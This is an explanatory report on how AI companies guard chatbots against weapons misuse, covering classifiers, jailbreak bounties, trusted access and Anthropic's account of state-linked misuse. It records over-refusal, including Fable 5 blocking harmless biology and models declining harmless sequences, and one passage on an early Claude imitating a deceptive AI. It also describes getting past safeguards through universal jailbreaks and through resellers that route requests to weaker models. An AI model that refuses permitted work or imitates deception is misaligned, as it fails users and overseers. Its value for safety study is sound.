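Classifiers can block an answer even when the model's training has failed. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers, after the "constitution" of written rules they are based on. Under one rule, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the chemical weapons treaty.

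Engineers use a language model to turn these rules into large numbers of invented conversations, some allowed and some forbidden, and train the classifier on them. They can do this without a chemist, but they need one to write the rules and check the borderline examples. A good classifier would learn to distinguish the third person from the student and the engineer by their stated intentions, while a filter that looked for words such as "ammonia", "leak" and "people" would block all three.

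Anthropic's early system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. The newer system reads each answer together with the request, because an answer may look harmless on its own but not when read with the question. First, a "probe" checks the numbers that Claude computes internally as it writes. This takes almost no extra computation because the numbers already exist. If the probe finds something suspicious, a second classifier, which uses more computation, examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe.

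Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that one suspicious word would be less likely to block an answer. Even so, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did. These false alarms would be a serious fault if the probe made the final decision, but they matter less when a flag only leads to a closer look.

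### The arithmetic of rare events

Companies need that closer look because dangerous conversations are so rare. Suppose that a chatbot has 100 million conversations in a day, 100 of them dangerous, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others. All these figures are illustrative.

The filter finds 95 of the 100 dangerous conversations. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the remaining 99,999,900, which is about 100,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is real, even though the filter classifies 99.9 per cent of all conversations correctly. Cutting the false alarms to a tenth would still leave 10,000, and about one alarm in 100 would be real.

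If a specialist needed ten minutes to read each flagged conversation, the company would need more than 2,000 specialists working eight-hour days. Nobody could recruit that many people with a background in chemical weapons defence.

Now suppose a second filter checks only the flagged conversations, catching 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and clearing 99 per cent of the harmless ones. It passes on about 90 real cases and 1,000 false alarms. One alarm in 12 is then real, and 23 specialists could read them all, but the two filters together miss about ten dangerous conversations, compared with five for the first filter alone.

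This calculation assumes that the second filter doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Two classifiers trained in the same way may both misclassify a news report about a chemical attack, in which case the second adds little. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a separate classifier agreed with each other less than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone.

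### How well Anthropic's classifiers work

Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers, described in 2025, with prompts designed to get round Claude's training. It reported that 86 per cent of the attacks succeeded against a model without classifiers and 4.4 per cent against one with them. The classifiers stopped about 95 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. They also made Claude refuse another 0.38 per cent of harmless requests and increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent.

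The 2026 version used much less computing power and refused fewer requests. Anthropic tested it in the background on a month of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of requests to the second stage for a closer look, and the whole system would have refused 0.05 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent at the older rate. Anthropic estimated that it added about 1 per cent to the computing required.

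It is less certain that the new system is harder to defeat. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, an approach that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on a rebuilt version of the older system. At that rate, they would have found about four in the new one, but even if the new system were no harder to defeat, there would be roughly a one-in-nine chance of finding one or none. The result is encouraging, but testers found too few weaknesses to show how much better the new system is.

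Determined testers have found gaps in these systems, and Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that fixing them had taken longer than the company had hoped.

Anthropic designed these classifiers around CBRN weapons and focused mostly on biological ones. Classifiers for explosives and other weapons followed in September 2026.

### The nuclear classifier

Nuclear weapons posed a different problem for Anthropic, because the people who best understood the dangerous information could not share much of it. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy.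 They wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see.

Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, which it announced on 21 August 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. To protect users' privacy, the company tested it on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the results. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the prompts about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent.

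The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it sounds. The three percentages are consistent only if roughly 80 of the 300 prompts, about a quarter, were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 50 would still have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of those 80.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged people who were only discussing them. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red-team staff, who were entering worrying prompts without knowing that it was running. This was a fairer test than the invented prompts because the staff had not written their questions with the classifier in mind.

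### OpenAI's biology safeguards and the bounties

OpenAI uses a similar combination of protections. Its earlier biology filter used a fast classifier to check only whether a conversation was about biology, then, where necessary, a second one that required more computing power. For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer while the model is writing it. Other systems look for patterns across several conversations, which could help catch someone who spreads a project over many harmless-looking questions.

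OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors (the chips that run AI models) to search automatically for "universal jailbreaks" in GPT-5.6. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and a universal one works on most forbidden questions in a field. The figure measures the effort OpenAI put into the search, not how often the safeguards work.

Both companies also pay outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks. In its 2025 programme for GPT-5, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get the model to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions with a single prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, offered the same amount for five questions, all about biology. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and private, and doubled the reward to $50,000.

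Anthropic sets testers eight biological questions and pays up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak. An average of more than 100 people a month took part between May 2025 and February 2026. Testers at both companies sign confidentiality agreements, so outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies for the results.

OpenAI needs its biosafety specialist to review the findings because a security researcher may recognize that the model has produced an answer it shouldn't have, but not know whether the answer is correct. A fluent answer full of errors would be a poor reason to pay $50,000, though it would still show that the filter had failed.

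By 2026 both bounties tested biology and left out chemistry. This fits the companies' view that biological weapons are the greater danger, but neither bounty tests how well the filters stop questions about chemical weapons or explosives.

### Reviewing conversations and banning accounts

An analyst reviews some of the alarms. In the ammonia example, the student's and the engineer's conversations should not trigger one, but the third conversation should. The analyst then has to decide whether the writer is serious, angry, joking or working on a novel.

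Chemical knowledge helps with this decision because a chemist can tell whether the questions are moving towards something that would work or jumping between ideas from films. They may also notice that someone is asking about a real plant's equipment in terms only an insider would use. An engineer could count how often the person mentioned ammonia, but that wouldn't distinguish an employee with a grudge from one worried about a faulty valve.

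If the threat looks credible, the company can ban the account and keep the evidence. A banned user could switch to another chatbot, so the company may also refer the case to the authorities. The specialist's assessment matters most in that decision, because people could die if a real plan goes unreported, and a mistaken report could send the police to a thriller writer's home.

In February 2026 Anthropic said it had given less priority to scanning past conversations for jailbreaks, because the results had not been "actionable enough". Five months later, it was looking for an analyst to improve how it handles suspicious conversations about chemicals and explosives, from detecting them to passing them on. These decisions are compatible because finding flaws in a filter is a different task from finding dangerous users.

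### Scientists' complaints about over-blocking

The worst false alarms came with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. When the classifier detected a biology question, the system passed it to an older, less capable Claude model, which Anthropic calls a "fallback". pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported an immediate backlash from AI researchers.

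Some of the blocked requests had nothing to do with weapons. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. The same article quoted a customer whose session triggered the safeguards after they had typed only "hello!". The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the over-blocking a running joke and quoted someone who said the model still would not explain how babies are made.

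Anthropic said it had expected the false alarms. It could have delayed the model by weeks or months while it improved the classifier, but chose to release the model for other uses with a very broad block. It also gave examples of beneficial work that a filter could mistake for harmful work. Scientists have to grow the organism that causes a disease to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom toxins.

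Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. On 7 August it reported that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85 per cent in its tests. Fable 5 could now help people much more often with laboratory results, symptoms and ordinary biology lessons.

This episode shows specialists' contribution more clearly than any job advertisement does. Much of the improvement came from a better description of what was harmless, which had to be written by someone who knew enough biology. But after the 85 per cent cut, about one in seven of the earlier fallbacks remained. Anthropic deliberately kept a safety margin that blocks some questions that are very probably harmless, and it continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design. It acknowledged that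 Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Outside researchers have also found large differences between models. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on screening a set of biological sequences that included both toxins and harmless sequences.

| Model | Declined to assess toxin sequences | Declined to assess harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
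| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were similarly cautious about toxins, but Sonnet 5 refused more than five times as many harmless sequences. Refusing more harmless work evidently doesn't add a matching amount of safety. Haiku 4.5 refused nothing, possibly because Anthropic considers it less capable and gives it lighter protections. All three models were doing protective work in this test, so even the refusals on toxins hindered a safety check.

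Users can't always predict what a model will refuse. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and software on routine and red-team biology tasks. Refusals varied between companies and sometimes between repeated runs of the same task.

### Trusted access

The companies accommodate professional scientists mainly through trusted access. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers, and it offers selected institutions a less restricted service.

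OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes another programme. To qualify, an organisation must prove its identity and describe research that fits its stated purpose. It must also have controls against misuse by its own staff, and tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. OpenAI can suspend access whenever it considers this necessary. Administrators can check that a laboratory exists, but only a specialist can judge whether the proposed work needs the blocked capability and whether the explanation makes scientific sense.

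Anthropic was exempting some customers from its classifiers before it launched Fable 5. It said in 2025 that its staff checked each organisation's legitimacy, information security and compliance with Anthropic's policies. By February 2026 one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people also had them. Users with US security clearances could also use a government version of Claude without the classifiers. With that many people exempt, one dishonest employee or stolen password could get around even a very good filter. Since November 2025 Anthropic has required large organisations to show that each exempted employee needs access. It rates misuse of an exemption as unlikely but "not implausible".

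Access to the strongest models came more slowly. In August 2026 Anthropic was still working with the US government to set up a programme for life scientists, and had enrolled its first participant. By November vetted life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to check for misuse.

These programmes may not help the engineer in the ammonia example. OpenAI's approved uses include vaccines, diagnostics, public health and other biological work, and Anthropic's programme is for life scientists. If a filter blocked an engineer's legitimate question about a toxic gas, the engineer would have to rephrase it, use a weaker model or wait for someone who knows chemistry to improve the rules.

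## What have such teams found in real use?

Anthropic's investigators have caught engineers using Claude to write software for missiles and armed drones, and scientists using it for biology that could be applied to either medicine or weapons. They have not published a case of anyone making a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon with Claude's help. The people they described were mostly trained professionals, many with apparent links to a state, rather than the unskilled loners described in Amodei's essay.

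These findings come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September. It runs to 154 pages, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, and covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic sorted the misuse into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, meaning here the secret copying of Claude's abilities into another model. It chose the most notable and novel cases and warned that they were not typical, so they don't show how common such misuse is. None of the weapons cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models.

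### What Anthropic can see

The first biological case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about a virus. Staff who reviewed the request noticed that the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. The classifier had blocked all the exchanges connected with the request, but staff investigated further and found an unofficial service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

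Governments, United Nations panels and outside researchers have usually uncovered weapons programmes by examining recovered hardware and public sources. An AI company may see the work much earlier, while people are still drafting a proposal or trying to fix a fault. It also has account records, which helped Anthropic link one user to Chinese military research institutions.

But Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude. It can't inspect a laboratory, check that an experiment took place or follow a user to another company's model. It could not verify one Russian team's claims of government funding, and it said its view of a Yemeni missile programme was limited. After banning an account, the company also can't see what the person does next.

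Anthropic has also failed to monitor some of its own traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that a setting intended for internal use had turned off blocking and logging. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the affected conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red teaming. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring, although staff relied on a model to select which conversations to read.

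For the biological cases, Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries. It said it was also withholding the specific agents and techniques, although it did name some of the viruses. The company wrote that the people involved were working scientists and that "we do not assert that they intended harm", so identifying them could put them at risk. This is a good reason for discretion, but it means outsiders cannot check the affiliations that made Anthropic suspicious. For the conventional weapons cases, the company named the country every time.

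### The five biological cases

The blocked grant application was for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for months. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The applicants wanted to study changes that might help the virus spread and escape the immune system. Such research can contribute to vaccines but can also produce a more dangerous virus.

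Anthropic banned the accounts and told government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator of the unofficial service was back within days, and the service began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, using software that Claude had largely written. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its results. Anthropic wrote that it had "disrupted the activity" in each of the report's cases, but in this one the disruption was brief. The classifier was more effective than the ban because it stopped the original request.

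The second case, also from May, concerned bird flu. A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how the virus adapts to mammals and causes severe disease. This knowledge could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early or help someone create one. The project was at an early stage, though the data suggested that the research group probably had samples of the virus.

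The researcher used two weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited and "primarily clerical". That judgment seems a little generous to the company, because it also reported that Claude had helped to plan the study, interpret data and decide which experiments mattered most. Those aren't clerical tasks, though the weaker models may have done them badly.

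In the other three cases, the classifiers hardly interfered. One customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application, from the central hypothesis to the statistics, in about an hour. The application was about how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, disable the immune system. The proposed experiment was meant to weaken a virus, which is partly why the classifier allowed the request, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defences. The applicant already had a laboratory equipped for dangerous viruses, so Claude mainly saved an expert some writing and planning.

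The fourth case involved a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new molecules based on them. The researcher was looking for painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the molecules in the catalogue cause paralysis. In the fifth, a researcher used Claude to redesign several toxins on a computer as part of a national research programme, with mostly medical aims. The researcher also wrote progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague.

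Anthropic had built its classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, but these users were trained scientists studying new compounds. Anthropic banned the accounts in the last two cases because the researchers were using Claude from countries where it isn't available. If they had been in a country where it is available, the company would have had to decide whether the science itself was unacceptable.

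Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but an unstated number had notable dual-use potential. McPhillips's CNN article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, described all 35 as potentially concerning, which misstates the finding. The search covered only institutions the company already distrusted, so it does not show how often Claude's other users do such work.

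### Did Anthropic find a weapons programme?

Anthropic took the cases as evidence that institutions linked to certain states were doing significant dual-use research and routinely getting around its controls to use Claude for it. It wrote that the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat made worse by Claude.

Some headlines went much further. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* stated as fact what the company had called uncertain, although the article later quoted Anthropic's disclaimer about intent. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* also said that researchers had used the models to develop such weapons.

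The experts who commented disagreed about how suspicious the cases were. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, New York Times). Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and also read the report early, saw real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly seeking AI's help. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was more cautious. He told the Times that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, but found it concerning that a military institution was doing it.

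Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, doubted that the military connection meant much. The US military also studies infectious diseases, to protect its troops, and all the pathogens in the report are current public health threats somewhere. In an interview for *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), Koblentz said it was impossible to tell what relationship, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. Koblentz would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding, and other evidence that the country had such a programme. Anthropic withheld nearly all the information that would let an outsider start looking for that evidence.

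The secrecy is also ambiguous. Koblentz accepted that people who hide their use of Claude may be hiding a weapons programme, but also that they may simply want the best tools for their careers. A second expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers seeking help that their American and European colleagues already have. This explanation fits the 30-day search well. If most of the scientists at these institutions were doing ordinary work and still had to conceal where they were, concealment is weak evidence of bad intent.

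Others distrusted the company itself. Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified", and mentioned accusations that AI companies spread panic to show off their models. Anthropic also had reasons to look vigilant because it was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, as the Associated Press noted in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. But it also disclosed that a banned operator had returned within days and that its model had written software for a missile programme, which it would have had little reason to invent for investors. A better reason for caution is that Anthropic chose the cases, and they support policies it already favoured, such as keeping advanced AI away from China's government.

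### Why Anthropic wants trusted access

Anthropic concluded that trusted access was "the only safe way" to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. A classifier can't reliably tell work on a painkiller from work on a poison, so the company needs to know who is asking and keep records so that it can investigate later.

The last three cases support the first half of that argument, that a filter alone is not enough, but give weaker support for trusted access as the remedy. Several of the researchers seem to have worked at genuine institutions, so a credential check would have confirmed that they were scientists. It would have excluded them mainly because of their country or employer. That might be justified for a military laboratory, but it would also keep out the civilian scientists who made up most of the 30-day search. People who have already used false identities to reach Claude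 would presumably also try them on an application form.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that it was uncomfortable for companies to make such value judgements for society without democratic oversight. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave Anthropic credit for catching the attempts and publishing them, but said "the bad news is that those efforts were voluntary."

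### Missiles, drones and a shopping list

Reporting on conventional weapons for the first time, Anthropic described six cases and said it had banned every account it could link to the people developing weapons.

| Country | What people used Claude for | How far the work had got |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | A test firing that apparently failed |
| Russia | Software for a swarm of explosive drones | Simulations, and code loaded onto real circuit boards |
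| China | A specification and proposal for a system to intercept torpedoes | A proposal of more than 200 pages |
| China | Software for jamming and suppressing air defences | Twelve versions, with targets in Taiwan added along the way |
| Russia | Buying goods with civilian and military uses | Supplier searches, requests for quotes and tender documents |
| China | Gathering public information on microwave and other directed-energy weapons | Briefings written for senior officials |

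The Yemeni group was running three programmes, including one for a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic did not name the group, but Volz and McPhillips both took it to be the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. Its members used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. Within hours of the failed test, the group asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever had a working weapon, but the ban could not take away the simulation tools it had already built, which don't need Claude.

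The Russian drone team seems to have been a handful of freelancers rather than a state body. They designed their drones to pick targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, but the freelancers had used it to work on one. Eight of the team's nine accounts contained only ordinary freelance jobs, which suggests that accounts used for weapons work are hard to spot.

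The other Russian case was even harder to detect. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked for supplier lists, price requests and tender documents, which all look like office work. The purpose was clear only from other documents, in which the manager told a superior that the arrangements would get around European trade controls.

Anthropic thought the people developing weapons already had the hardware and the relevant expertise. Claude helped them work faster and did some of the work for them. This uplift differs from the kind measured in the companies' biological trials, which tested whether beginners could do something new. It is also easier to believe, because these models are best at writing software and an engineer can test the result in a simulator.

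### The new explosives and weapons classifiers

After finding these cases, Anthropic introduced classifiers to detect and block requests about high-yield explosives and weapons development. It published no figures for how many dangerous requests they catch or how many harmless ones they block. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), released the same day, acknowledged that the classifiers would be imperfect because the engineering involved also has civilian uses, but argued that starting with flawed classifiers and improving them was better than doing nothing.

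The same publication described tests in which models wrote flight software for a simulated drone. Claude Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80 per cent of launches. Across all settings, it succeeded on only 20 per cent of its 540 launches, and the less capable Sonnet 5 succeeded on 0.7 per cent. No model could reliably handle the hardest settings. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not measured uplift directly and that a shortage of materials would still hold many groups back. It also tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Kimi K3 did poorly at guidance but fairly well on some easier tasks, and Anthropic's classifiers have no effect on people who use it.

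None of the six cases involved making explosives, so it is unclear why Anthropic included explosives in the same set of classifiers. Anthropic may have had cases it did not publish, or it may have been filling a gap it already knew about. The policy manager was supposed to help build this kind of system, but it is not public whether anyone in that job worked on this one.

### Why are there no chemical weapons cases?

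The seven areas don't include chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The two toxin cases come closest to chemical weapons, since toxins poison people and don't spread from person to person, but Anthropic treated them as biology.

People may still have tried. Anthropic selected its cases for novelty, and it may have left out a chemical case because it was routine or too sensitive, or because the police were involved. A crude request that Claude refused at once would not have made an interesting case study. The investigators may also have missed attempts.

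The omission is still some evidence, though weak, that they had found nothing dramatic. In its February risk report, Anthropic put chemical and biological weapons in the same threat model and listed classifiers, later monitoring and threat intelligence as protections, so it was at least supposed to be looking for both. A serious chemical plot would have been notable and novel. The public evidence about Claude and chemical weapons still comes from tests, such as those Axios covered in February.

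### What OpenAI and others have disclosed

Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its own platform for biological weapons. OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024. It had reported on more than 40 networks by October 2025, when it published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which gave scams, cyberattacks, covert influence and repression by authoritarian governments as examples. Its 2026 reports covered similar misuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) included a romance scam run from Cambodia, and the *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described fake online personas criticising the United States. Google has written about attempts to copy its models' abilities.

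In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that the people it caught were adding AI to "old playbooks" to move faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities. That description would also fit most of Anthropic's conventional weapons cases.

The nearest equivalent for OpenAI came from journalists at the Wall Street Journal, who reported in July 2026 that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT, in or after the summer of 2025, how to make poisons or biological weapons. According to Gizmodo's summary, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), some of the answers were simple enough for a high school student to follow, and experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of them "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the newspaper that most of the requests were about poisons, that it trains its models to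 decline harmful requests, and that it contacts the police when it sees a credible danger in the real world.

The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* added that OpenAI had lowered GPT-5's risk rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after its release. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid obstructing health researchers. No law required the company to report the users.

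These users resemble the people in Amodei's essay more than Anthropic's virologists do. The story is the best public sign that ordinary users ask such questions, but it doesn't show how many intended harm. Some were probably curious or writing fiction, and a person who asks about poison is more likely to have one victim in mind than thousands. An accurate answer may also give little uplift. Pearl thought reliable books were probably still more dangerous than chatbots, and mentioned a report that members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram had asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, which a motocross manual could also have taught them.

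## Could the work itself spread dangerous knowledge?

The work could spread dangerous knowledge, though theft and carelessness are more likely causes than a model learning from its own safety tests. Teaching a system what to refuse requires somebody to write down what is dangerous, which is why Hare asked in March whether such work was ever safe. The Jerusalem Post reported a concern that hardening a model might expose it to more weapons-related data during training and testing, even if developers told it not to use that data.

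The objection has force because specialists sort and check public information about weapons, which is scattered and sometimes wrong. Their threat models put an attacker's steps in order, and their marking guides pick out the details that make an answer useful. A novice who obtained these files would get work they couldn't do themselves. The material could leak through a model's training data, its test sets, the examples used to build its classifiers, or the people who handle it.

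### Training data

Developers don't need as much dangerous text to train refusals as the objection suggests. Each training example needs a dangerous request and a suitable refusal, but neither has to contain the answer.

Models learn most of their knowledge earlier, in pretraining, by predicting enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained on ordinary text with models trained on the same text with dual-use biology removed. The first model had learned more of that biology, although no weapons specialist had taught it anything. If companies stopped employing specialists, their models would still have this knowledge, and the companies would know less about what their models had learned.

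Some safety methods expose a model to hazardous text. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes one in which developers leave hazardous sentences in the training text and put a special marker before each, so that the model learns what it must later refuse. The model keeps the knowledge, and the method assumes that only the company controls the marker, so it would be a poor choice for a model that anyone can download.

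O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false information about biological threats, but this often raised its score on their test instead of lowering it. They suspected that the false documents had made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess some answers, so it may not have learned anything useful to an attacker. Still, the result shows that safety training can have effects its designers didn't intend.

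### Test sets

A model does not learn from taking a test, because its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay the same unless developers later train it on the questions or on a record of the session. That can happen by accident if someone publishes the material and a company then collects it from the web along with other training data.

Other safety research has spread the behaviour it studied. Anthropic published transcripts from a study of a deceptive AI, and an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes behaved like the AI in the transcripts, according to system card passages quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Anthropic removed most of this behaviour with further training. Willison noted that it also began adding "canary strings" to the transcripts it publishes. These unique sequences of characters let developers find a document and leave it out of training.

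Canary strings work only if developers search for them. *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on LessWrong, reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could reproduce one, which suggests that documents containing it were in their training data. Those documents may have been discussions of a test rather than the test itself. A Google employee replied that the company searches for the text of the questions instead, which the employee considered the stronger method.

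Developers can reduce the risk by keeping a test private, as OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific did with theirs. They can also use harmless questions, from which anyone who obtained them would gain little. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes most of its biology tests as benign stand-ins, which cover skills such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Much of the outside research relies on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself.

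Harmless questions measure danger less directly, and some are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, against 25 per cent for random guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Even well-chosen harmless questions can't show whether a model would give a usable answer to a real weapons question. To test that, a company has to write some dangerous questions, and it needs people who know the answers.

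### Classifier data

A classifier produces a score or a decision, so its users can't simply ask it for what it has learned. The examples used to build and test it are a greater risk. In the Anthropic study *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) had no labelled documents for checking their classifiers, so they made some by having a non-refusing version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmful CBRN questions. For one of the six methods they compared, they also trained a model on harmful documents so that it would recognise similar text, though they chose a different method in the end.

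Claude could probably already have produced most of what the examples contained, but collecting them put a lot of dangerous text in one place. Filtering a large body of text does the same, because the rejected documents form a collection. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the text they had removed.

That was sensible, because such collections are expensive. O'Brien and colleagues cited a cost of more than $200,000 for the WMDP questions and documents, and thought good data might be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. This is reassuring about attackers who start with nothing, but it also makes a company's own collection worth stealing.

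Hackers have already breached one of the AI industry's suppliers. Mercor hires experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In spring 2026 it confirmed a breach that began with malicious code in a widely used software tool, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). A criminal gang claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). In June, Mercor told its experts that the breach had affected their personal information (*Notice of Data Breach*, 2026).

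None of these accounts mentions weapons material, but the breach shows that a company's own security is not enough to protect sensitive work if its contractors hold copies.

### Staff and contractors

A chemical weapons specialist already knows about the weapons when hired, but learns about the safeguards on the job, including which questions get past them and which details the model gets right. They would remember some of this after leaving, and a dishonest employee could sell it.

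In April 2026 a small group on the chat service Discord gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies because it was good at finding security flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, says that one member was a contractor for Anthropic and that information from the Mercor breach helped the group find the model. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access.

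The group gained access to a model, not to weapons research, and reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. But the same combination of an insider and stolen information could expose a test set. Companies can reduce the risk by giving fewer people access and by leaving the most sensitive details out of the files. The NNSA, for example, gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for its nuclear classifier without the secrets behind them.

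### Removing weapons text from training data

If models learn about weapons from public text, developers could remove that text before training. Anthropic published experiments on this in August 2025, as did O'Brien and colleagues.

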